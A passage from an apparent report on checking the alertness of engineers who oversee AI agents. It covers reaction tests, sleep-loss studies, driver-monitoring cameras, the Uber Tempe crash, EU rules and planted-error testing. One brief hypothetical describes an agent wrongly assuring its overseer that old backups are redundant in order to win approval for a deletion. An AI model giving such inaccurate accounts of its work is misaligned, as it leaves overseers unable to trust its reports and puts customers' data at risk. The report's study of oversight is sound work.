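Here that gives 100 × (1 − 13/65), or 80 percent. Astronauts on the International Space Station have received feedback on their reaction tests in this form.

### How much the shorter test loses

In the same laboratory experiments, Basner and colleagues found that the 3-minute test distinguished rested from sleep-deprived people less well than the 10-minute test. The effects were 22.7 percent smaller on average, which they considered acceptable because the test was 70 percent shorter. Earlier 90-second versions were not sensitive enough.

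Later researchers disagree about whether the two versions are interchangeable. In *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task*, Benderoth and colleagues (2021) found that response speeds on the two tests correlated at between 0.72 and 0.89, and that the short test detected both sleep loss and alcohol. In *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022) gave both tests every two hours to 83 adults, who went through five short nights, 36 hours without sleep and several nights of recovery. They checked whether each person's results on the two tests rose and fell together, and judged the agreement too weak for the short test to replace the long one. This comparison is more relevant to an employer, who would test the same few engineers repeatedly to see when one of them had got worse. A pass on the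 3-minute test is therefore weaker evidence of alertness than a pass on the 10-minute test.

### Hours awake compared with alcohol

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of sleep loss with those of alcohol, which most managers will find easier to interpret than an extra lapse or two. Its 40 volunteers stayed awake for 28 hours in one session, and in another drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol concentration reached about 0.10 percent. After 17 hours awake, their average performance had fallen as far as it did at 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in Australia and much of Europe. After 24 hours, it was roughly as poor as at 0.10 percent.

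The volunteers were keeping a cursor on a moving target, not taking the PVT, and other tasks give different alcohol equivalents. soon.works' *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?*, a software vendor's review of this research, notes that an Australian study of the same question found the equivalence at 17 to 19 hours awake on only some tests. That study, sponsored by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, compared 28 hours awake with measured doses of alcohol in 39 transport workers and soldiers. Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) write in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* that the earlier comparisons suffered from practice effects and a poor choice of statistic.

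The PVT responds to both alcohol and sleep loss. *Ethanol and sleep loss* compared four doses of each and found that reactions slowed as the dose of either increased. It is fair to tell an engineer that a night without sleep can slow reactions as much as several drinks. But the comparison doesn't extend to all of alcohol's effects, such as overconfidence, and 17 hours awake is not a natural threshold. In experiments like Dawson and Reid's, people's hours awake increase as the night goes on, so the body clock accounts for part of the decline. Someone who gets up at 3 p.m. for a night shift reaches 17 hours at 8 a.m., when their body clock is already starting to make them more alert.

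### People misjudge how sleepy they are

Nuclear operators may report their own fatigue. The best-known evidence against relying on engineers to do this instead of testing them comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003). The researchers randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights and kept another 13 awake for up to 88 hours. Performance got steadily worse in the four- and six-hour groups, but the volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness did not rise to match, and they were largely unaware of the decline.

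soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* explains that after two weeks of sleeping six hours a night, people performed about as badly as after one night without sleep. This is a serious deficit, and they thought they were coping. People often quote the result as equivalent to two nights without sleep, but that is the upper end of the results.

Van Dongen and his team found that lapses depended on the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day over the experiment. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, 2.16 hours over that threshold, which adds up to about 30 hours in 14 days. An engineer who had slept badly through a two-week product launch would still have much of that excess at the start of the next shift, and you couldn't tell from their roster or last night's sleep.

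A separate laboratory gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky and colleagues, 2003) reports that the three-hour group's lapses increased steadily, while speed in the five- and seven-hour groups fell at first and then seemed to level off. Both experiments found that moderate sleep loss harms performance, but their results differ on whether performance keeps getting worse as the sleep loss continues.

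### Evidence from work and simulated work

Airport luggage screening is the closest analogue to approving an AI agent's requests, since both involve judging one item after another, most of them harmless. In *Fitness for Duty*, Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein (2011) used data from 36 volunteers who stayed awake for about 33 hours. Every two hours, the volunteers took a 3-minute PVT and judged simulated x-ray images of bags, a quarter of which contained a gun or a knife. Worse PVT results predicted less accurate weapon detection.

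This is the best evidence that employers can use a reaction test to learn something about screening performance, but the study differs from AI oversight. The volunteers were not professional screeners. Their PVT and screening results both got worse as the night went on, so the study mainly shows that the PVT tracks the average effect of sleep loss on screening. It is weaker evidence that the PVT can predict which of two engineers will miss a bad request at 4 a.m. An overseer may also see one harmful request in a thousand rather than one in four, and the harm is seldom as easy to recognize as the outline of a gun.

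Ferguson, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations*, used the test in harsher conditions, with 88 volunteer firefighters on a simulated wildfire deployment of three 12-hour day shifts. The firefighters dragged hoses and raked debris. Some had eight hours in bed between shifts and others had four, and the researchers heated the building to about 34°C for some of them. In each two-hour session, the firefighters took a 5-minute PVT and several other tests while still in their protective clothing.

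Ferguson and colleagues judged the PVT the most sensitive objective test. Performance on it worsened markedly when heat was combined with short sleep, and recovered after a full night in bed. Reaction time on a task that required people to hold back some responses changed slightly more from the start to the most tiring session, but tracked the recovery less well. The firefighters' ratings of their own fatigue changed as expected for the group, but the best rating scale explained only 11.5 percent of the variation in PVT speed. A scale that can show that a crew is tired may therefore be of little use for identifying its slowest member.

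Neither experiment shows what happens when a company uses the test every day. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, analyzed 95,493 tests that staff at PHI Health, a US air ambulance operator, took on iPads in 2019 and 2020. Anyone with 12 or more errors failed, and 2.1 percent of tests ended that way. At the start of a shift, staff also reported their sleep over the previous 24 hours:

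| Reported sleep | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 951 | 4.5% |
| 4 to 7 hours | 26,323 | 2.4% |
| 7 to 9 hours | 27,340 | 1.5% |
| Over 9 hours | 2,333 | 2.3% |

Mollicone and colleagues take the threefold difference between the shortest sleepers and those with 7 to 9 hours as evidence that the test and its threshold suit safety-critical work. But more than 95 percent of those who had slept under four hours passed. Some of them may have been fit, which the study can't confirm because it has no independent measure of fitness, but the threshold is lenient. Mollicone and colleagues report that scores of 8 to 11 errors, which pass, are typical of people who have been awake for more than 16 hours or have a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 percent. In addition, 37 percent of the fails at the start of a shift came from people who reported 7 to 9 hours of sleep.

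Staff in the operations control center failed 4.2 percent of their tests, the highest rate of any named role, compared with 0.8 percent for pilots. They are desk workers on 12-hour shifts, and their work resembles an AI overseer's more closely than that of anyone else in the study. Mollicone and colleagues attribute differences between roles largely to schedules, but they had no data on age, which also affects reaction time. There is little other research on such workers. Marvin, Schram and colleagues (2023) reviewed 43 studies of fatigue in emergency services for *Occupation-Induced Fatigue and Impacts on Emergency First Responders* and found none on call-center staff.

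Staff failed 10.6 percent of their first two tests, a much higher rate than on later ones, and the analysis excludes those first two. A new overseer evidently needs a couple of practice runs before a fail can be treated as a sign of low alertness, although researchers often describe the PVT as almost free of learning effects.

Five of the nine authors worked for Pulsar Informatics, which sells the testing software, and the other four for PHI Health. They did not release the data, citing commercial restrictions. Mollicone also helped to validate the 3-minute test in the laboratory. Nobody outside the two companies can check the numbers, though none of this makes them wrong. The study covers a trial phase in which the employer did not act on a fail unless the staff member chose to stand down. People may behave differently when a fail means losing a shift.

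### Other tests of impairment

Companies also sell tests based on tracking, shape comparison and eye movement. Like the PVT, these are meant to detect impairment whatever its cause, so a failed test doesn't show whether the person slept badly or took a sedating medicine.

In a tracking test, the user keeps a cursor on a target that moves unpredictably. Dawson and Reid found that such a task can detect the effects of a night without sleep. Ferguson and colleagues tried a commercial version, the 60-second Occupational Safety Performance Assessment Test (OSPAT), which employers in several industries use to check fitness for work. Scores barely changed during their simulated deployment. The test may detect only fatigue more severe than two nights of short sleep produce. Its scoring formula is a trade secret, so outside researchers cannot determine whether the task or the scoring explains the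 weak result.

AlertMeter is a test in which the user looks at a group of shapes and reports whether one differs from the rest. Jesse Owen and Patrick Sherry (2021), with US Department of Transportation funding, compared it with the PVT and a sleepiness questionnaire and found that the results agreed well. This is useful support from outside the vendor, but agreement with the PVT shows only that AlertMeter measures something similar, not whether either test predicts mistakes at work.

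Eye tests record how quickly the pupil reacts to a flash of light or how fast the eyes jump to a new target. Michael Russo and colleagues (2003) measured both in volunteers on restricted sleep and found that eye jumps slowed and pupils reacted later in those allowed three hours in bed. People can't easily control these reflexes, which makes the tests attractive to employers. But evidence that sleep loss changes a reflex does not establish that a particular headset classifies people correctly, and the US National Safety Council has noted that most commercial impairment detectors lack peer-reviewed support across different populations and causes of impairment.

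The PVT has by far the most independent research behind it. An organization considering another test should ask for an independent study that compares its results with performance on tasks similar to the job.

### Slow reactions and poor judgement

An employer measures an engineer's reactions as a proxy for whether the engineer would notice that a deletion plan is wrong. Basner and Dinges argue that many kinds of mental work involve attention, which could explain why sleep loss harms so many of them. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether sleep loss impairs every process that depends on attention.

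Some evidence supports the link. Besides the luggage-screening result, Benderoth and colleagues found robust correlations between the 3-minute PVT and three of four aviation-related tasks. Other findings suggest that reaction speed and reasoning don't always change together. Ferguson's firefighters also had to recall details of an emergency pager message, and their recall scores hardly changed even as their reactions slowed. But the recall test was scored out of three, so it could easily have missed a modest decline. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, tested 51 intensive-care nurses over 12-hour shifts. Accuracy on a working-memory task and the ability to ignore distracting letters varied with hours worked, but the ability to switch between two rules did not.

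Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, deprived the same people of sleep on several occasions and found that some were consistently more vulnerable than others. But the effects on how sleepy people felt, how well they processed information and how well they sustained attention varied separately. An engineer whose reactions stay quick through a sleepless night could therefore be among those whose thinking suffers most.

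A pass is even weaker evidence of competence. Sleep researchers value the PVT because aptitude has almost no effect on the score, which lets them attribute a change to sleep. Suppose the agent explains that the old backups are redundant because a newer copy exists, but the newer copy is missing one customer's records. An engineer who passed the PVT with two errors can read that explanation attentively and approve it because it sounds right. To catch the mistake, they would have to know what the copy should contain and take the trouble to check it.

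A failed test is more informative than a pass. Someone who repeatedly takes more than a second to notice a bright counter, even when responding to it is their only task, is likely to miss things in a scrolling log as well. A confirmed fail is therefore reasonable grounds for keeping someone off duty, while a pass shows only that they could pay attention for three minutes.

### What a test at the start of the shift misses

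An alertness test passed at 10 p.m. is out of date by 4 a.m., and the pass can also hide an older sleep debt. After ten hours in bed, people who are chronically short of sleep perform normally for the first several hours after waking, then deteriorate much faster than rested people, especially at night. A test at the start of the shift would measure them when they perform best.

In the air ambulance data, staff failed 2.0 percent of tests at the start of a shift and 3.7 percent of mid-shift tests, most of which followed night flights. The nurses in Jing's study had significantly more lapses after 8 and 12 hours of work than before work or after 4 hours. Their average reaction time did not change significantly, so a hospital that tracked only the average would have missed the decline.

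Repeating the PVT during a shift interrupts oversight, because the test demands full attention and the overseer cannot watch the AI system while taking it. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes the same point about air traffic controllers and uses the PVT only as an offline benchmark for sensors. The nurses in Jing's study took their tests in a quiet room about 50 meters from the ward, which is possible only if someone else is looking after the patients.

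An AI company could do the same by pausing the agent or by having a second overseer take over during the test, with extra time for the handover. Engineers who only answer requests could take the test between requests, as long as nothing urgent arrived. Shortening the test further is less promising. *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild* (Perzl, Riedl and Thomas, 2023) tested 46 people daily on smartphones for two weeks and reported promising results from a 30-second PVT. But it studied everyday changes in concentration, and such a brief test gives a sleepy person even less time to falter.

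Sleep inertia can leave on-call staff unfit just after waking, even if they are well rested. Adam Wertz and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition*, had nine volunteers add two-digit numbers just after waking from a full night's sleep. The volunteers did worse then than at any point in the next 26 hours, which they spent awake. The worst effects passed within about ten minutes, but some remained for up to two hours. Sleep inertia tends to be worse when people wake from deep sleep or in the early hours of the morning.

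Laboratory research on the PVT offers little evidence about people who have just woken up. In their short-sleep experiment, Basner and Dinges left out the 8 a.m. test, taken just after the volunteers got up, because sleep inertia might have distorted it. That was reasonable for a study of sleep loss, but the published figures therefore don't show how well the test separates fit from unfit engineers in the minutes after a pager wakes them. An engineer who fails then may pass 20 minutes later without any more sleep. If the agent's request can wait, the company could hold it and repeat the test. Otherwise, someone who is already awake should decide.

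## Cameras and sensors that track alertness continuously

Unlike reaction tests, cameras and wearable sensors can keep measuring alertness while the overseer works. Most of the evidence about them comes from driving. This evidence is relevant because a driver whose car steers and controls its own speed is overseeing an AI system, and must still watch the road and take over when the system fails.

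### From a signal to an alert

A sensor records a signal, such as video of the driver's face at 30 frames a second. Software then extracts a feature from it, such as how far the eyelids are open in each frame, and combines the readings from the last minute or so into a score. When the score crosses a threshold, the system sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat or notifies somebody else. The designer chooses the time window and the threshold, which affect how many sleepy people the system misses and how many alert people it disturbs.

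| Signal | What the software calculates | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelids | Share of time with the eyes nearly shut | Poor light or a covered face |
| Gaze | Seconds spent looking away from the task | Looking is not the same as noticing |
| Head position | Nodding or drooping | Often appears only once a person is very sleepy |
| Steering | Fewer small corrections, more large and abrupt ones | Works only while the person steers |
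| Heart rate | Change from the person's usual level and rhythm | Stress, exercise and caffeine also change it |
| Brain activity | Strength of the slower rhythms linked to sleepiness | Needs electrodes and is sensitive to movement |

The best-known score is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. By the usual convention, an eye counts as closed when the lid covers at least 80 percent of the pupil:

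PERCLOS = 100 × (time with the eyes at least 80 percent closed / time during which the camera can see the eyes)

Suppose a camera records a driver for one minute. She blinks 15 times, and each blink closes her eyes that far for about 0.1 seconds, for a total of 1.5 seconds. If she is rested, her PERCLOS is 100 × 1.5/60, or 2.5 percent. If she is sleepy, her lids might also droop shut three times, for 2, 3 and 4 seconds, which raises the total to 10.5 seconds and her PERCLOS to 17.5 percent. With an illustrative threshold of 15 percent, the alarm would sound.

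Averaging over a minute makes the score stable but slow to respond. If the same driver blinked normally and then fell asleep for 3 seconds, her PERCLOS would reach only 7.5 percent and the alarm would not sound. In those 3 seconds, a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 60 meters. A designer can add a separate alarm for any single long closure. Lowering the threshold instead would also set off false alarms for people who squint into the sun. Looking down causes errors too, because the eyelids lower and a camera may mistake this for the eyes closing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has sponsored a road trial of the Driver Fatigue Monitor, a device that estimates PERCLOS, to find out whether it made driving safer.

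Carmakers first judged drivers' alertness from how the car was being driven, rather than from drivers' faces. The first production system, Volvo's Driver Alert, used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Many later systems relied mainly on steering, often combined with journey time and time of day. But when a car steers itself and the driver only oversees it, lane position reflects how well the software is driving, not how alert the driver is. A company that tried to infer an engineer's alertness from typing would have the same problem, because someone who only watches an AI agent types almost nothing.

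### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

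The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By design, if it could no longer avoid a crash, it left hard braking to the operator. About 6 seconds before the impact, the operator had looked down towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

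She would probably have passed most of the checks in the nuclear industry's program. She had had seven hours available for sleep and had been driving for about 45 minutes. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment by alcohol or drugs, although nobody took a blood sample and only a police drug-recognition expert examined her, at the scene. She had also completed three weeks of training, driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received an award for her performance a few months earlier. A drowsiness alarm would not have helped, because she was awake.

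Uber had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers told investigators they checked the videos at random, but they could not document how often. They admitted they usually looked only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company had also removed the second person from the car in the autumn of 2017, partly to run more vehicles.

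The camera helped establish what had happened but did nothing to prevent it. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two hours. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

### What the European Union requires of cars

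The EU has required such a distraction warning in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the car to warn a driver whose gaze has stayed on the lower part of the cabin for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h, or for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a matching regulation by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

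Under the 3.5-second limit, the operator in Tempe would have heard a warning about 2.5 seconds before the impact, with the car some 50 meters away. At best, that is barely enough room to react and brake. But she had been looking down for long periods throughout the trip, so the warning would probably have sounded many times by then.

The official spot check of advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems needs only one test driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. The European Commission also lets testers repeat a trial because of uncertainties it describes as "inherent to all ADDW systems". The car may switch the warning off while it is steering itself, provided that the automated system includes suitable driver monitoring. UN rules for automated lane keeping already require such monitoring to confirm that the driver can take over. In practice, this monitoring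 may be no better. The NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists driver monitoring limitations among the safety issues the agency found when investigating crashes with Ford's partial automation.

An older rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), requires a drowsiness warning when the driver reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. People rate themselves on this scale from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"), and level 8 means that they are sleepy and need some effort to stay awake. The manufacturer must validate the warning system on at least ten people, who rate themselves about every five minutes as they drive.

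To pass, a system must have an average sensitivity above 40 percent, or above 35 percent if the test takes place on an open road. For example, if ten drivers in a simulator each become drowsy once and the system warns only five of them, it passes with 50 percent. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20 percent. The counting also favors the system, because a warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is 7 or more, but a miss counts only if the driver reaches 8.

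The calculation does not count false alarms, so a system that warned everyone constantly would score 100 percent on sensitivity. The rule requires manufacturers to minimize errors but sets no minimum specificity. The European Commission says it wanted a realistic and attainable standard for immature technology. That standard is defensible for a chime that briefly annoys an alert driver, but it is much too low for deciding whether someone may go on supervising a dangerous system, because a pass would mean very little.

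### How accurate the sensors are

Published results are often far better than the EU minimum. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a systematic review of research up to October 2025, reports that systems combining several signals have exceeded 95 percent accuracy in some experiments. One method based on slow eye movements reached 99.89 percent under controlled conditions. But the review also reports that camera measures can lose more than 40 percent of their performance in low light or when something covers part of the face. An engineer working at 4 a.m. in a room lit mainly by monitors would be hard to assess with these measures.

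These figures also depend on the ground truth, meaning what the researchers accepted as proof of drowsiness. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features* summarizes earlier systems that use brain activity measured by electroencephalography (EEG), with accuracies between about 73 and 92 percent. One team defined drowsiness by how slowly people responded when the car left its lane, another by a button that drivers pressed when they felt drowsy, and a third by a clinical standard for scoring sleep. The team with the highest result used PERCLOS, so its 92 percent shows that brain signals agree well with eyelid closure. It does not show that either measure predicts mistakes.

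The EU's ground truth, drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness, can also be wrong, because people who are chronically short of sleep underrate how sleepy they are. Such a driver may report a 6 when a 9 would be more accurate, and the validation would then count the system as correct for not warning them. The scale is still better than a casual question about tiredness. According to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, its developers built it alongside recordings of brain activity and eye movement, after finding that people missed targets on an attention test when their eyes rolled slowly and one of the slower brain rhythms grew much stronger.

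Measuring brain activity usually requires electrodes on the head, though it might seem the most direct way to track alertness. *Multi-Index Driver Drowsiness Detection Method Based on Driver's Facial Recognition* judges the method barely viable as a product for cars, partly because movement disturbs the signal. An engineer at a desk moves less than a driver but would still have to wear the electrodes all night.

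In the United States, Congress has told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that stops impaired people from driving, and NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports to Congress on progress. The agency reviewed breath sensors, touch sensors, cameras and software that tracks driving behavior, and none yet meets the legal requirement to work passively and accurately, according to Carscoops' *Federally Mandated Driver Surveillance Tech Faces Delay After New Findings*. In 2024 NHTSA had already named false positives as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart. An employer can take an unfit person off duty without knowing the cause, as nuclear plants do. But it needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, because a chime that may be enough for a distracted overseer is useless for a drunk one.

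### Air traffic controllers and ship navigators

Air traffic controllers watch screens for rare problems, so their work is more like an AI overseer's than driving is. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* tested a Garmin sports watch on 38 working controllers and 13 trainees. The watch recorded heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, breathing rate, blood oxygen and the manufacturer's own stress score, which the researchers combined into a single index of strain. The aim is continuous monitoring, but the researchers took readings of only about two minutes, before and after a shift or a simulator session.

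The researchers compared the index with the PVT in both groups and with the Karolinska scale in the trainees only. Among the trainees, the index correlated with slower reactions (0.63) and greater sleepiness (0.54). Among the working controllers, it had almost no correlation with reaction time (−0.12), and its change over a shift was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a single PVT in the field may be too noisy a benchmark. That is plausible, but there is still no good evidence that the watch tracked how alert these controllers were at work.

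It is also unclear whether a high or low index should trigger an alarm for a bored engineer on a quiet night. A faster heart rate counts as higher risk on the index, which makes sense for an overloaded controller. In quiet work, though, the researchers expect vigilance to fade as the body calms down, so they interpret a falling index as consistent with declining vigilance. Yet the trainees with a lower index reacted faster and felt less sleepy. The study also did not measure how often an alarm would sound for someone who was fit.

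*A predictive decision-support framework for monitoring navigator functional states using psychophysiological modeling* (Kucherenko, 2026) presents a method for predicting a ship navigator's condition from physiological data and a model of the body clock, adaptation to the work, and the build-up of fatigue and stress. Kucherenko tested it on data from a bridge simulator and from ships at sea. Unlike the fatigue models that planners apply to rosters, it uses the individual's own measurements. A company could in principle use such a forecast to find a replacement before an engineer became unfit, but would first need to show that the forecast predicts missed problems, not only physiological changes.

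### What an overseer's eyes reveal at a desk

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans. In the last case, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. A gaze monitor would have correctly recorded all 12 as attentive, but it would not have shown that their attention was on something other than the gorilla.

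The EU's distraction rule has the same limitation. It covers where drivers look, and lets manufacturers decide whether to try to detect "cognitive distraction", when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. That gap probably matters more for someone who oversees an AI agent, because an engineer can look at every line of a deletion plan and still misunderstand it, while a driver who looks at a pedestrian in good light will usually recognize what they see.

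Looking away is also harder to interpret at a desk than in a car. For a driver at speed, 3.5 seconds with the eyes on the floor is dangerous whatever the reason. An engineer who looks away from the agent's log for a minute may be thinking, or checking a claim against the documentation on another screen, and both are part of good oversight. An alarm that went off whenever engineers looked away would encourage them to keep their eyes on the log even when they should be checking something else. Posture is even more ambiguous, since leaning back can mean boredom or concentration.

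The driving thresholds do not carry over either. The evidence behind them comes from people who look mostly into the distance, while someone reading a screen blinks less and often looks slightly downwards, which lowers the lids. A company would need to test any alertness score on its own overseers, with their own screens and lighting, and check whether the score predicts how well they catch harmful requests.

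Gaze data can still show that the engineer did not read a request. Adults typically read around 240 words a minute, so a 400-word request takes about 100 seconds. If the engineer's eyes rested on it for only 5 seconds before the approval, they did not read it. A gaze of two minutes would be inconclusive, because they may have read it carefully or been thinking about something else. A camera can also detect an empty chair or a sleeping engineer. This would be useful for someone who works alone at night, with no colleague to wake them, although a button that they must press every few minutes would do much of the same job without filming anyone.

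### Fatigue, emotions and personal data in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Langer and colleagues explain that inferring a physical state such as fatigue remains lawful, and the Act's preamble gives detecting tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example. On this reading, an employer may use a camera to detect that an engineer is falling asleep. A system that reported the engineer's sadness or anger would be banned unless the employer could justify it on safety grounds.

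The same signals can reflect both fatigue and emotion. The controllers' watch measured heart rate, which rises with effort, fear, anger and coffee, and one of the five inputs was a stress score. The researchers describe their work as part of emotion recognition, even though they wanted to detect a loss of vigilance. A vendor could sell almost the same software as a fatigue monitor or as a tool for reading employees' moods, so it matters greatly what the employer does with the output. A cautious company could have the system output only a fatigue warning and keep no stress or mood score that a manager might later use.

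The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately gives special protection to health data, and to biometric data processed to identify someone. The European Commission's distraction rule for cars shows how a designer can respect the limit on biometric data, since it allows a camera in the cabin but forbids the system to use it to identify the driver. The older drowsiness rule is stricter and requires the system to work in normal operation without any biometric information.

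Employers usually know which employee is being monitored, so even a fatigue score on its own is personal data. The monitoring data may also be health data, because months of fatigue scores could reveal a sleep disorder and heart recordings could reveal an irregular heartbeat. If it is, the employer needs a specific legal ground for collecting it. Consent is a weak ground, since European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request. The employer will often also have to assess the risks to employees before using the system.

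The AI Act could well classify a tool that scores overseers' alertness as high-risk, because its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. Once the duties for such systems take effect, the employer would then have to assign a competent person to oversee the alertness tool as well.

### Who sees the result

The Tempe crash is the clearest example of why monitoring is useful. A chime early in the drive might have saved the pedestrian's life, and it would only have interrupted the operator's television show. Monitoring is the only check that covers the whole shift when an overseer works alone, and a timely warning also protects overseers from mistakes they might later be blamed for.

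Workers can reply that a camera installed for safety seldom stays one. Uber's video reviews led the company to dismiss nine of the 18 operators whom it caught using phones. Few people would defend those nine, but the same recordings could show how often someone yawned or left the desk. The controllers' study itself warns that employers could use monitoring to punish people rather than support them. Even for private cars, where no employer is involved, The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the cabin camera the most contentious part of the new rules. (The headline overstates them, because manufacturers may use other technology, as Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out.)

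The error rates strengthen the objection. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (2026) raises the concern that a detector may work well for some drivers and poorly for others. If a system mistakes one engineer's naturally narrow eyes for half-closed ones, it will raise false alarms about that engineer every night, and a manager who sees only the totals may conclude that the engineer is always tired.

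Much of the dispute is about where the data goes. The EU's rules for cars require a closed loop, in which the system keeps only the data it needs to function. Uber's later system sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. An AI company could choose something in between. Software on the engineer's own computer would process the images and delete them at once, warn the engineer first, and alert a colleague only if the engineer didn't respond within, say, 30 seconds. The company would lose a record that might reveal that an engineer dozes off every week, but engineers would have less reason to cover the lens or hide their tiredness from a supervisor who could have replaced them.

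## Planted errors and review records as tests of attention

An employer can test whether an engineer would notice a mistake in a deletion plan by planting one and recording whether the engineer catches it. A camera can show only that the engineer looked at the plan. Reviewing also leaves records, such as how long each decision took and how often the engineer refused. Planted mistakes and these records are evidence about the oversight itself, while reaction tests and sensors measure the overseer's physical state.

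A missed planted error shows that oversight failed, but not why. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. An engineer may miss a planted error because they are sleepy, trust the agent too much, or don't know what the backups contain. A test that can reveal failures with any of these causes is useful to an employer who mainly wants to know whether harmful requests would get through.

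### How airports plant threats

Threat image projection (TIP) is software in airport x-ray machines that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Airports use it because real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. The software adds a threat image to 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

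The software picks the threat and its position at random. If the screener presses the alarm button, a message immediately shows whether the image contained a planted threat. If it did, the screener must inspect the bag again with the threat removed. Otherwise, staff search the bag. If the screener doesn't react to a planted threat within a set time, the screen shows that they missed it. The score is the percentage of planted threats the screener detects, so finding 170 of 200 gives a score of 85 percent. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

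Buser and colleagues checked whether this score predicts how well screeners find real objects. They compared the TIP results of screeners at one European airport with the outcomes of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50 percent higher odds of catching the item. This is good evidence that planted errors can separate stronger overseers from weaker ones, although covert tests are also staged.

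The score is less reliable as an estimate of how many real threats a screener would find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic, for example because a weapon lay where no terrorist would hide it or seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags. Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the airport's average hit rate of 88 percent probably overstates how well its staff would detect real threats.

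Adrian Schwaninger, a Swiss psychologist, co-wrote both studies. US authorities keep their TIP performance data secret, which makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the findings hold elsewhere.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets appear in well under 1 percent of cancer screenings and baggage checks.

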